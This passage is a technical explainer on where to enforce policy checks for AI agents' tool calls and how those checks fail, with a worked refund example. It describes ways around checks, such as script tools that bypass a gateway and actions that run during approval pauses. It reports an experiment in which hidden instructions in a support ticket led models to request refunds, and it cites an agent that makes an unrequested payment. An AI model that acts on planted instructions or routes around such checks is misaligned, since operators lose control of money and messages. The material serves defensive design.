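# Where to evaluate tool-call policies for AI agents, and how the checks should fail

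## What a tool-call check is and what it is made of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using other software. For example, a customer-support agent can look up an order, e-mail the customer and refund a payment. Each of those steps is a *tool call*, a request by the agent to run a function that reads or changes something outside the model. Before a tool call runs, a *policy check* tests whether policy allows it and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person".

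Policy checks are one kind of runtime guardrail. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses that term for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an agent's actions during execution. Operating-system designers were already working on the underlying problem in the 1960s, for human users and their programs, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*), but nobody writes down an agent's sequence of calls in advance. The agent's model chooses the next step from text that mixes instructions with tool results, so a sentence in a customer's e-mail can influence a refund.

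### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. For anything else to happen, a surrounding program, which developers often call the orchestrator, has to read that text and act on it. The two take turns:

1. The orchestrator sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns either a reply or a structured tool call, for example `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount of $40.
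3. The orchestrator parses the call and runs the function of that name, which typically sends a request to another system (here, the payment service).
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

No money moves until the function in step 3 runs. Before then, the orchestrator has the whole request (the tool's name, its arguments and the agent it came from) in a form that a program can inspect. Stopping the call here leaves nothing to undo. Once the payment service has accepted the refund, the company has to recover the money from the customer. Similarly, nobody can reliably recall an e-mail after it is sent. Koch therefore puts runtime controls at the tool-dispatch boundary, where the orchestrator hands a call to a tool.

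Filtering the conversation is a poor substitute for checking tool calls. *Mind the GAP*, a study Koch cites, found that safe behaviour in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls. Limiting the tool list is not enough either. Leaving `issue_refund` off the list is a good control for an agent that never needs it, but an agent that does need it should still not refund every order. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorized to do.

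A check at dispatch doesn't cover what the tool does afterwards. One call can set off effects in several other services. It can also queue an e-mail, and the reason for sending it may no longer apply by the time it goes out. Zhou and Zhang give the example of someone withdrawing approval for a message while it waits in the queue. One check at the start may not be enough for delayed effects like these.

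### The four parts of an access-control system

Two bodies of standards supply the names for the components. One is a guide from NIST, the US standards agency: Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, describe systems that decide on requests by evaluating facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. The other comes from the standards consortium OASIS, whose policy language is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013). A successor is in draft, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which keeps most of the model and drops the dependence on XML. For tool calls, four parts matter:

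- The **enforcement point** holds a tool call and lets it through or stops it.
- The **decision point** applies the policy to the call and computes the answer.
- The **policy store** keeps the current rules. People write and test them through a separate interface, the "policy administration point".
- The **source of facts** supplies data that the rules need and the call does not contain. The standards' name for it is "policy information point".

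For the $40 refund, the enforcement point holds the call and sends the decision point a description of it. Suppose the policy allows a refund if the customer paid for the order, has had no earlier refund on it, and would get back no more than the price. The call contains only an order number and an amount, so the decision point has to fetch the payment history from the order database, which is the source of facts here. Adding a "price paid" argument to the tool and reading the price from it would be a mistake, because the model fills in the arguments and would be supplying the evidence for its own request.

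Hu and colleagues stress that these parts can be placed together or apart, and describe two arrangements. In one, an enterprise runs a central decision service that sends its decisions to the enforcement points. In the other, each local organization runs its own decision point, and all of them use a central policy store. An engineer could fairly call either design "centralized". People also use the word for a gateway, which is a proxy on the network path that enforces decisions for many agents, and for a single shared database of facts.

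These designs behave differently when a network link breaks. Enforcement points that rely on a central decision service can no longer get an answer, while those that use local decision points still can, under the last policy that arrived, provided the necessary facts are also reachable. So a reviewer learns very little from hearing that authorization is centralized unless they also know which of the four parts is central. The decision point alone can be in the agent's own process, a sidecar (a separate process on the same machine), a gateway, or a shared service.

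### The reference monitor

Wherever the parts sit, they have to meet some conditions before anyone can rely on them. The classic statement comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs. A barrier around the machine is no use against somebody inside it. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be:

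- always invoked;
- tamper-proof;
- small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

For a check to be always invoked, every tool call must pass the enforcement point, with no other route to the tool. This property is called *complete mediation*. Anderson argued that if the mechanism is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully verified. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a tool that runs arbitrary scripts. If a script can reach the payment service directly, even a flawless check on `issue_refund` protects very little.

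The tamper-proofing requirement affects where the check should go, since an agent that can run code in the same process as the check may be able to alter it. The check must also be small so that people can examine it thoroughly. Confidence in its security has to come from that examination because, as Anderson observed, a system's security state is still unknown after a team of testers tries to break in and fails.

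The study also showed how a real system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, fell short. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had succeeded against it. A team that adds a policy check as one function inside a large agent framework has a similar problem, because any other code in the framework that can reach the tools then belongs to the checking mechanism too.

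Anderson stated that the concept assumes protected communications and reliable identification of users. For agents, the enforcement point must therefore identify the calling agent by some means other than a name the model writes into the request.

### Defaults, and what happens without an answer

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including complete mediation. They wanted complete mediation to hold during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. They were also wary of remembering the result of an earlier check to gain speed, because every remembered result needs updating when someone's authority changes.

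Another of the eight principles is *fail-safe defaults*, which means the system should deny access unless a listed condition permits it, rather than allow access unless a listed exception forbids it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a developer adds a `change_address` tool and forgets to write a rule for it. If the policy lists permitted calls, the agents' attempts to use the tool fail, and somebody complains the same day. If it lists forbidden calls instead, the tool works, and the gap may stay open until somebody exploits it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, but this one is easy to follow for tool calls because the operator knows which tools exist.

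Fail-safe defaults cover the case where the check works and finds no permission. They don't cover a check that breaks. Two further terms describe that case:

- A check *fails open* if the call proceeds when the check cannot give an answer.
- A check *fails closed* if it refuses the call when it cannot give an answer.

A system can easily follow the first principle and still fail open. For example, a team might write a careful list of permitted calls, then wrap the request to the decision point in an error handler that lets the call through after a timeout. The rules may be sound, but the system doesn't apply them while the decision point is down.

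The OASIS standards help here because they separate cases that a yes-or-no interface runs together. In the OASIS draft a decision point returns one of four results. Permit and Deny are the obvious ones. NotApplicable means that no policy covered the request, and Indeterminate means that the evaluation failed, for example because a fact was missing, the policy had a syntax error or a computation went wrong. An enforcement point with a "deny bias" refuses on NotApplicable. For another type, the draft leaves the behaviour after NotApplicable or Indeterminate undefined, so whoever builds the enforcement point has to choose. (There is a fifth case, in which the decision point returns nothing at all because it has crashed or the network is down.)

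Under the same draft, a decision point whose policy bundle names no starting policy returns NotApplicable to every request. If someone ships such a bundle by mistake and the enforcement point stops calls only on an explicit Deny, every refund goes through, while the decision point replies promptly and looks healthy on every dashboard.

A permission can also come with a duty, which the OASIS draft calls an obligation. Under the draft, an enforcement point may act on a Permit only if it understands the obligation and can carry it out. For example, if an operator allows refunds on condition that the enforcement point first writes a log entry, a full disk would stop refunds. Similarly, if the check's result is "ask a person" and nobody replies, the check has no answer, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens to the call.

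Failing closed is usually the safe choice for refunds, but it can also cause a security violation. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use among the three basic kinds of violation, along with unauthorized release and unauthorized modification of information. An attacker who can overload the decision point can get past the policy if the check fails open, or cause an outage if it fails closed.

### Fixed rules and checks that ask another model

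The policies described so far consist of fixed rules, which always give the same answer for the same call, policy and facts. The alternative is to send the call, perhaps with the conversation that led to it, to a second language model and ask whether the call should proceed.

Koch proposes a way to tell which requirements suit a fixed rule. It starts from a plain statement of the objective, and the second step is to rewrite that statement as a tuple,

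$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle,$$

where $a$ is who acts, $x$ the kind of action, $r$ the resource it affects, $\phi$ the precondition, $\delta$ the decision, $\epsilon$ the evidence to keep and $o$ the accountable owner. For the refund, $a$ is the support agent, $x$ is issuing a refund and $r$ is the company's money. The precondition $\phi$ is a paid order with no earlier refund and an amount within the price; $\delta$ is allow if $\phi$ holds and deny otherwise; $\epsilon$ is a log entry; and $o$ might be the head of payments. Every slot fills easily, which is a good sign.

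Only some policies work as runtime rules. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive orders" does, and so does requiring human approval above €5,000. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" doesn't, because no program can decide it before the call runs without a great deal of simplification. For a customer e-mail, a fixed rule can confirm that the recipient's address matches the one on the order. Deciding whether the text promises something the company won't honour takes judgement, and a model may be the only automatic check available for that.

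A second model that judges tool calls reads text that an attacker may have written, so the same trick can work on both the agent and its judge. The model is also far too large to satisfy Anderson's third requirement. It is slower than comparing two numbers, and it is often another remote service that can time out.

Koch cites two results on accuracy. On the WebGuard benchmark, frontier models without specialized safeguards caught fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions. ToolSafe, a guardrail, reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average. Both results predate the strongest current models, which may well do better. A 65% reduction would still let about a third of the harmful calls run, which is hard to accept for a check on refunds but perhaps tolerable for a check on tone.

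Fixed rules go wrong in a different way. Zhou and Zhang note that a fixed rule can test only what the system observes, and that its correctness depends on whether the translation from the written requirement preserved the meaning. For example, a rule that caps each refund at the order's price does not stop an agent from refunding a thousand different orders.

Many designs will combine fixed rules with a model, and it then matters which can overrule the other. If the model can only turn an "allow" into "deny" or "ask a person", an attacker who fools it still faces the fixed rules. Janus, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, instead passes calls that its standing rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. This spares people many questions, but the assistant could mistakenly allow a call that no rule had approved.

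### The worked example

Placement, caching and failure behaviour are easier to judge with numbers, so suppose a company has 100 customer-support agents that together make 100 tool calls a second. These figures are illustrative.

| Kind of call | Per second | Per hour | If the check wrongly allows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 95 | 342,000 | The agent sees data it should not have |
| E-mails to customers | 4.9 | 17,640 | The message is out for good |
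| Refunds, $40 on average | 0.1 | 360 | About $40 leaves the company |

Normally, the company refunds $4 a second, or $14,400 an hour. An average agent makes one call a second and issues a refund roughly every 17 minutes.

A single misbehaving agent can make 10 calls a second. If every call is a successful refund of average size, the agent pays out $400 a second, or $24,000 a minute, a hundred times what all the agents together normally refund. But total traffic rises only from 100 calls a second to 109, which could look like an ordinary busy period on a graph of overall load. If the agent sends e-mails instead, it sends 600 a minute, about twice what the whole group normally sends.

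## Choosing where the allow-or-deny decision is computed

Suppose one of the support agents has just requested a call to `issue_refund` for $40 on order A1009. The call must still go from the orchestrator to the payment service, and a designer can have the allow-or-deny decision made at any of five points along the way. The same rule could run at each point, but the choice determines what information the rule can use, who can edit it and how long each check takes.

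### One refund in five places

| Where the decision is made | Information at hand | Can it change the call? | Who controls the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | Arguments, full conversation, this agent's earlier calls | Yes | The team that builds the agent |
| Sidecar | Arguments, plus whatever passes through it or the orchestrator attaches | Yes, if it forwards the call itself | Whoever administers the machine |
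| Gateway with its own engine | Arguments, the caller's credentials, calls from every agent behind it | Yes | The platform team |
| Central service that a gateway asks | What the gateway sends, plus company-wide data | Only if the gateway carries out its instructions | The security team |
| The tool's own server | Arguments, the caller's credentials, the tool's own records | Possible, but rarely wise | The tool's owner, perhaps an outside vendor |

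Many agent frameworks let developers register a *hook*, a function that runs after the model picks a tool and before the tool executes. *Secure Agents*, a blog post that favours this placement, cites hooks in Claude Code, Pi and OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime on similar lines, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorizes them. For the $40 refund, a hook can search the conversation and find that the customer only asked where the parcel was. The other four places don't have that text unless the orchestrator sends it. But a hook has no information about the other 99 agents, and the people who build the agent usually write the hook's rules too.

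*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) is a sidecar that acts as a local proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Its default policy is a file in the user's home directory. Edits conveniently take effect without a restart, but an agent that can write to the file could relax its own rules. A sidecar's policy should therefore belong to an account that the agent can't use.

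Calls from many agents pass through a gateway, so it can enforce a rule such as "no agent may issue more than ten refunds an hour" and keep counting when an agent restarts. A hook that keeps its count in memory would start again from zero. Multiple copies of the gateway need a shared counter, or an agent could issue ten refunds through each copy.

A central service can also use company-wide data, such as the fraud team's list of suspicious accounts, and the security team can edit the rules in one place. However, every check requires another network trip, and an outage of the service affects every gateway at once. The service evaluates only the description that the gateway sends, so a rule about amounts can't work if the description leaves out the amount.

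The payment service has the best information about payments. Suppose two agents handle the same complaint and both request a refund for order A1009 at the same moment. A gateway looks up the order twice, finds no earlier refund either time, and lets both calls through. The payment service can lock the order's record, check it, and issue the refund in one database transaction, so the later request fails. Its check also covers callers that aren't agents. But it has no access to the reason for the call, and if an outside company runs the service, the business using it may not be able to add rules.

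Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outside address. The policy allows each step on its own, so a check that judges one call at a time allows the whole sequence. Tallam proposes withdrawing the agent's permission to send outside messages for the rest of the session once it has read the document. Similarly, in Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, the record of what a task has already touched can only reduce what the task may still do.

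A hook can keep that record in memory, while a gateway needs a reliable session identifier on each call and a database to look up the session in. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a library that computes policy decisions for agents, keeps no state. The program that calls the library submits a complete snapshot of the situation each time and enforces the decision. If the snapshot omits the confidential document, the library can't take it into account.

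### Stopping a call and rewriting it

A check can also change a call before it runs. Tallam proposes six interventions beyond allow or deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, now hosts the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which defines hooks that agent platforms should offer. It is separate from Microsoft's similarly named document. According to a press release in CIO Influence, the policy behind each hook returns allow, deny or modify.

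Only a component that a tool call passes through can rewrite the call. A central service can send the gateway an instruction to lower an amount, but the gateway has to support that instruction and carry it out.

Rewriting a tool call works well when the call only reads data. Tallam describes a mail connector that opens a user's entire mailbox when the task concerns one thread, and proposes restricting retrieval to that thread. The support company could add the current customer's account number to every order search. In both cases, the agent gets less data back and the rewritten call changes nothing in outside systems.

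Changing a call's arguments works less well for money. Suppose the agent requests a $60 refund on a $40 order and the gateway lowers the amount to $40. Unless the gateway reports the change, the agent may well email the customer to promise $60. A better response is to deny the call with a reason ("the customer paid $40") and let the model try again. The new call then goes through every check.

*Secure Agents* makes a related complaint that gateways return HTTP status codes and leave the agent to guess what went wrong. The post concludes that the decision belongs in the agent's process, where a hook can give the model a readable explanation. That doesn't really follow, because a gateway can also return a readable explanation if its developers write one.

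If a system rewrites tool calls, the final check should come after the rewrite, because any earlier check evaluated a different call. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, is a good model. When its API server receives a request to create or change something, components that may modify the request run before those that only validate it, so the final check applies to the request that will take effect.

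Human approval raises the same issue. OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft chapter on agents, requires the system to show the approver the complete parameters and cryptographically bind the approval to them. If a person approves a $40 refund and a later component changes the amount to $45, the approval should no longer be valid.

### How much delay each placement adds

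An agent often needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next, so the delays add up over a task. For a task of 40 calls in sequence:

| Check | Delay per call | Delay over 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine beside the agent (Tallam) | about 5 microseconds | 0.2 ms |
| Local proxy (Aravind) | 0.198 ms | 8 ms |
| Distant central service (assumed) | 80 ms | 3.2 s |
| Language model as judge (Son) | 358 ms | 14.3 s |

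Tallam reports "single-digit microseconds", and the table uses 5 as a typical value. The 80 ms is an assumption for a distant service; one in the same data centre would usually be much faster. The slowest figure is from *Governed MCP* (2026), for which Son built a checking system that uses a 7-billion-parameter model (small by current standards) to judge whether each call is dangerous.

Whether these delays matter depends on how long the rest of the task takes. Tallam estimates that an agent's action takes between 100 ms and several seconds, mostly because of the model and the tool. At 2 seconds a step, 40 steps take 80 seconds. The local proxy's 8 ms would be too short to notice, the distant service would add 4%, and the model judge would add 18%. If each step took 100 ms, though, the distant service would nearly double the length of the task.

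The measurements are rough. Aravind timed 14 test calls on a Mac, so the reported 95th percentile, 0.745 ms, is the slowest of the 14. He calls this policy evaluation latency, so it may exclude the time spent passing messages to and from the proxy. Tallam timed the core of a policy engine and has not yet tested the full architecture with a live agent. Carrying out a decision can take far longer than computing it. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds and that a live check on the security of the agent's machine can take hundreds.

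Even so, the rows are so far apart that better measurements are unlikely to change their order. Fixed rules are very fast when they run nearby, and most of the delay comes from network trips and language models. In Son's system, all the fixed-rule layers plus the log entry take 11.3 microseconds, while the model takes about 30,000 times as long.

Capacity is a bigger problem for the model judge than delay. Son's prototype handles one judgement at a time, so it can process only about 2.8 calls a second. The support company's agents make 100 calls a second, which would require at least 36 judges. If the company sends only e-mails and refunds to the judge, two judges are just enough for the resulting 5 calls a second. But one misbehaving agent making 10 calls a second would exceed their combined capacity and delay other agents' calls in the same queue. Limiting each agent's calls before the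 model runs reduces this risk, and Son's pipeline includes such a limit.

Son also gives a reason to accept the delay that the model adds. On a benchmark of 101 tool calls that he labelled himself, the full system stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it stopped only 10 of the 37. The rules in that test were general ones, such as patterns for known attacks, and had to cover everything from file access to deception. A refund rule is much narrower, and comparing the amount with the price paid doesn't need a model. The result is more relevant to checking the text of e-mails, where an extra third of a second hardly matters.

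### Inside the agent's process or outside it

Designers of these systems disagree about whether the decision should be made close to the agent. Tallam argues that it must be. His architecture checks an agent at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, and he wants to avoid a network trip at each one. If one action passed all seven points and each trip took 80 ms, the checks would add 560 ms to the action and more than 22 seconds to a task of 40 actions. He also wants decisions to consider the agent's plan and session, and that information is easiest to get near the agent.

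The speed argument supports a sidecar as well as an in-process hook. Tallam counts a sidecar as close enough, and Aravind's figures suggest that it adds about 8 ms over 40 calls. The better argument for a hook is that it already has the conversation, which a rule may need. Sending the conversation to another component takes work and exposes customers' data in one more place.

Son argues for putting the check outside the agent's process, because code running inside that process can skip the check or overwrite its answer. He puts it in the operating system's kernel and runs the agents in a sandbox above it. Most companies can't adopt this design as it stands, because Son wrote a new operating system for it. They can still keep the decision out of the agent's memory by using a gateway or a sidecar that runs under a separate account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* also recommends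 an independent approval boundary. In its example, an agent processing an approved invoice finds a subscription renewal, infers that paying it would help with the task, and attempts the payment.

OWASP's draft chapter requires "application logic or a policy engine" to make access decisions, never the AI model itself. This requirement does not support Son's position, because an ordinary hook is application logic and can meet it while running inside the agent's process. For budgets, such as a task's spending limit, the draft even requires enforcement inside the orchestration runtime and rejects a single cap on token spending at a gateway as insufficient. OWASP has since released version 1.0 of the full standard, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, so anyone who has to comply should check the final wording.

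Microsoft describes its library, an in-process decision point, as deterministic and fail-closed, but the library only computes verdicts, and the host program has to enforce them. If a developer forgets to call the library before one of the tools, or writes code that ignores a "deny", the library can't stop the tool call.

Separating the decision from its enforcement resolves part of the disagreement. Tallam wants the decision computed near the agent, but he relies on network, identity, endpoint and data controls to enforce it. For example, the identity system might issue a credential for the payment service only after a refund passes the check. If an agent skips the check, it has no credential and the payment service rejects its request. This helps only if the agent can't forge the decision, which is a good reason to prefer a sidecar to a hook for anything that moves money.

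Kubernetes faced a similar choice. For years, operators who wanted their own rules for its API server had to run a *webhook*, a remote service that the API server calls for each relevant request. In 2024, a built-in alternative called ValidatingAdmissionPolicy became stable. Operators write rules in CEL, a small expression language, and the API server evaluates them itself. The developers wanted to spare operators from running another service and to remove the delay and outages that come with a remote call. They kept webhooks because some checks need outside data or more logic than the built-in rules can express.

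Kubernetes runs its rules in the API server's process, which the person or program making the request does not control, so it is not a precedent for hooks in agents. The closest equivalent for tool calls is a gateway with its own engine, which avoids the trip to a central service and keeps the decision outside the agent.

For the support company, this suggests a mixture:

- **Reads** go to a sidecar. They make up 95% of the traffic, and their rules need little beyond the agent's identity and the customer's account number.
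- **E-mails** go to the gateway, which compares the recipient's address with the order and then asks a model about the text.
- **Refunds** also go to the gateway, which enforces the limit of ten an hour for each agent. The payment service then checks the order itself, under a lock.

The limit of ten refunds an hour is well above the average agent's 3.6, and it caps what a misbehaving agent can pay out at about $400 an hour, compared with $24,000 a minute without it. The mixture is also fast. In a task with 39 reads and one refund, even with a distant central service that takes 80 ms per check, the checks would take about 88 ms in total if the service evaluated only the refund, compared with 3.2 seconds if it evaluated every call.

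### A common format for the question

With several decision points, a company doesn't want a separate integration for each one. In January 2026 the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, approved a common format by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, as OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records. The specification is Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, and people often call it AuthZEN after the working group behind it. It defines what an enforcement point sends to a decision point and what comes back. For the refund, the request could look like this:

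```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-17" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund", "properties": { "amount": 40 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "A1009" }
}
```

A request can also include a `context` field for circumstances such as the time of day. The reply contains a true-or-false `decision` and can include its own `context`. In principle, the company can replace the decision point behind the gateway without rewriting the gateway.

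A denial arrives with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, because the decision point successfully evaluated the request. A gateway that treats any 200 as permission would therefore let every denied refund through. Status 401 means that the enforcement point failed to prove its identity to the decision point.

An enforcement point can also batch several questions into one request. Checking access to ten documents on a distant service would then take one 80 ms trip instead of 800 ms for ten requests in sequence. But the decision point evaluates each question independently, so batching doesn't help with rules about sequences of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an outside message.

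Gazitt and colleagues leave a good deal open:

- The policy language and the internal design of the decision point are out of scope. Two products that both support the format may need completely different policies.
- The decision point should authenticate the enforcement point, but the method is up to the implementer.
- The decision point has to trust the information it receives, even a "price paid" that a gateway has wrongly copied from the model's arguments.
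- The reply's `context` can carry reasons, obligations or a request for stronger authentication, but its meaning depends on the implementation.

The last gap could easily cause trouble. Suppose the decision point returns "true" with an instruction to lower the refund to $40, and the gateway doesn't understand the instruction. The OpenID specification allows the gateway to reject the decision but doesn't require it to, so the gateway could pay the full amount. A company that relies on such instructions should adopt the OASIS draft's stricter rule on obligations and test that its gateway follows it.

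There is no third value for "ask a person" either. According to OpenID Foundation (2026), the working group took up a draft on approval requests in June 2026. The draft covers cases where policy can't authorize an action until somebody has approved it or met some other condition.

The specification also doesn't define how to turn a tool call into a request. A second project, COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), addresses that for MCP. Its draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, February 2026), adds to each tool's description a mapping from the tool's arguments to the fields of the request. The mapping for `issue_refund` could name the order as the resource and put the amount in the context. For a tool that copies a file, the mapping can produce two questions, one about reading the source and one about writing to the destination.

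At least one field must come from the caller's access token, which helps prevent an agent from getting someone else's permissions by writing a different name into its arguments. The gateway or the tool's server normally queries the decision point. The agent's program may also query it before making the call, but the server may not trust that program, so the draft lets the server run its own check. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* adds that a denial under COAZ is returned as a protocol error, so the tool can't run. Cerbos sells authorization software, and its co-founder Olivier is one of the draft's two authors.

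In the February draft, the mapping comes from the tool's server, even when a gateway enforces the policy. The payments team could therefore leave the refund amount out of the mapping by mistake, and there would be no amount to compare with the security team's refund limit. Reviewers should check the mappings as carefully as the policies.

Naming is another weak point. *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026), a post on the working group's mailing list, notes that COAZ covers only tool calls and deliberately doesn't standardize names for actions and resources. One team might call its tool `issue_refund` and another `credit_customer`, and a central rule about refunds would have to list both. The drafts announced in July in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) add a default mapping for every MCP method, so a gateway can authorize basic messages even if the tool's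 developers have declared nothing. Individual tools can still override the defaults, so a company that wants one refund rule for all its tools has to agree on the names itself.

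## Making sure no tool call can skip the check

In the support company's design, the gateway limits each agent to ten refunds an hour. Suppose a developer later adds a `run_script` tool for tidying spreadsheets, and the machine that runs the scripts also holds the payment service's key. A script can then request refunds directly from the payment service, bypassing the gateway and its limit. The payment service still rejects a second refund on the same order, but it has no hourly limit, so a misbehaving agent could again pay out $24,000 a minute.

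Complete mediation depends on every route to the tool, so a reviewer has to look for routes as well as read the rules. Common ones include:

- a tool that nobody connected to the check;
- a general-purpose tool, such as a shell or a browser, that can do the same thing as a checked tool;
- a call that the framework runs while a person is still deciding, or after somebody has cancelled the task;
- another program that holds the same credential, such as a maintenance script.

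### Checks that share a process with the agent

If the agent's program crashes, an in-process hook stops with it, but this is harmless because the tool calls stop too. The danger is that the program keeps making tool calls without running the hook, perhaps because a framework upgrade changed how tools start. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that such guardrails operate under the agent's own authority, so nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. The paper reports no experiments, but the documentation of two widely used products describes concrete gaps.

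According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, tool guardrails cover only the functions that developers define as tools. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. Guardrails on the user's input run alongside the model by default, so a tool may already have run before a guardrail rejects the input. OpenAI also says that in a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle of the chain could issue a refund without triggering either kind, so the refund tool needs a guardrail of its own.

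In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, so the model can't override them. But a rule about a shell command matches the text of the command, and there are other ways to start the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about files cover the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens files itself. For those cases Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, a restricted environment whose limits the operating system enforces on every program inside it.

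According to a guide from the University of Vermont, the sandbox governs shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. An organization that wants to protect a file therefore needs both a permission rule and a sandbox setting. The guide also describes "deny" rules that an administrator can set in Claude Code and users can't override. These rules qualify the argument of Kaptein and colleagues, because they allow central control of an in-process check, although enforcement still depends on the process.

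### An approval pause that didn't hold back other actions

Suppose the support company requires a person's approval for refunds above $200. A customer reports that a $300 order never arrived. In a single turn, the model requests the refund and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund for a supervisor, who rejects it after the e-mail has gone out.

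In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks for this kind of failure. The test programs used no language model, because Khan was testing how each framework behaves once it has a set of calls to run. Each program was a small workflow of ordinary functions that wrote to a log instead of causing a real side effect, so Khan could tell exactly when an action happened and how many times. Khan defined what counted as a failure before running each test.

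| Framework | Did a parallel action run during the approval pause? | Did an action run twice after the pause? | Did an action take effect after cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes |

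CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause to test. In all five implementations that do have an approval gate, the pause stopped its own branch of the work and a parallel action went ahead. (LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so these are four independent designs.)

Running independent branches in parallel is normal, and no framework formally promises otherwise. Khan complains that the names and documentation lead operators to expect a complete stop. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole workflow.

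Actions ran twice in LangGraph because it resumes by running the paused step again from the beginning. If that step had issued a refund before pausing, it would issue another. The cancellation failures in the Python frameworks involved tools running on a separate thread, which kept running after the caller had received confirmation of the cancellation. Timeouts varied more. The OpenAI SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, which at least avoids giving false assurance that the tool will stop.

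To check that the examples weren't unusual, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each had one approval gate and one to three actions with side effects. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. So an approval gate does protect the action directly behind it. A faster supervisor wouldn't stop actions that share its step, because they finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject them.

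Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that were likely to produce the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action ran during the pause:

- GPT-4o: 133 of 300 runs
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56 of 300
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26 of 300
- DeepSeek: none of 300

The action got through every time a model requested it in the same turn as another call. The rate was 100% largely because the test put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The figure of 215 is the number of times models requested the calls together, on tasks chosen to encourage that.

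On more ordinary tasks they rarely did. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

That caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and e-mailing them is the same kind of job. An attacker can also encourage models to request actions together. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash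 in none. LangGraph executed all 121 refunds during the pause.

Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates may be out of date. The framework results don't depend on the model, though a new framework release could change them. There is less evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, but no user in those reports described a parallel action taking effect while a person was deciding.

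### Holding each action outside the framework

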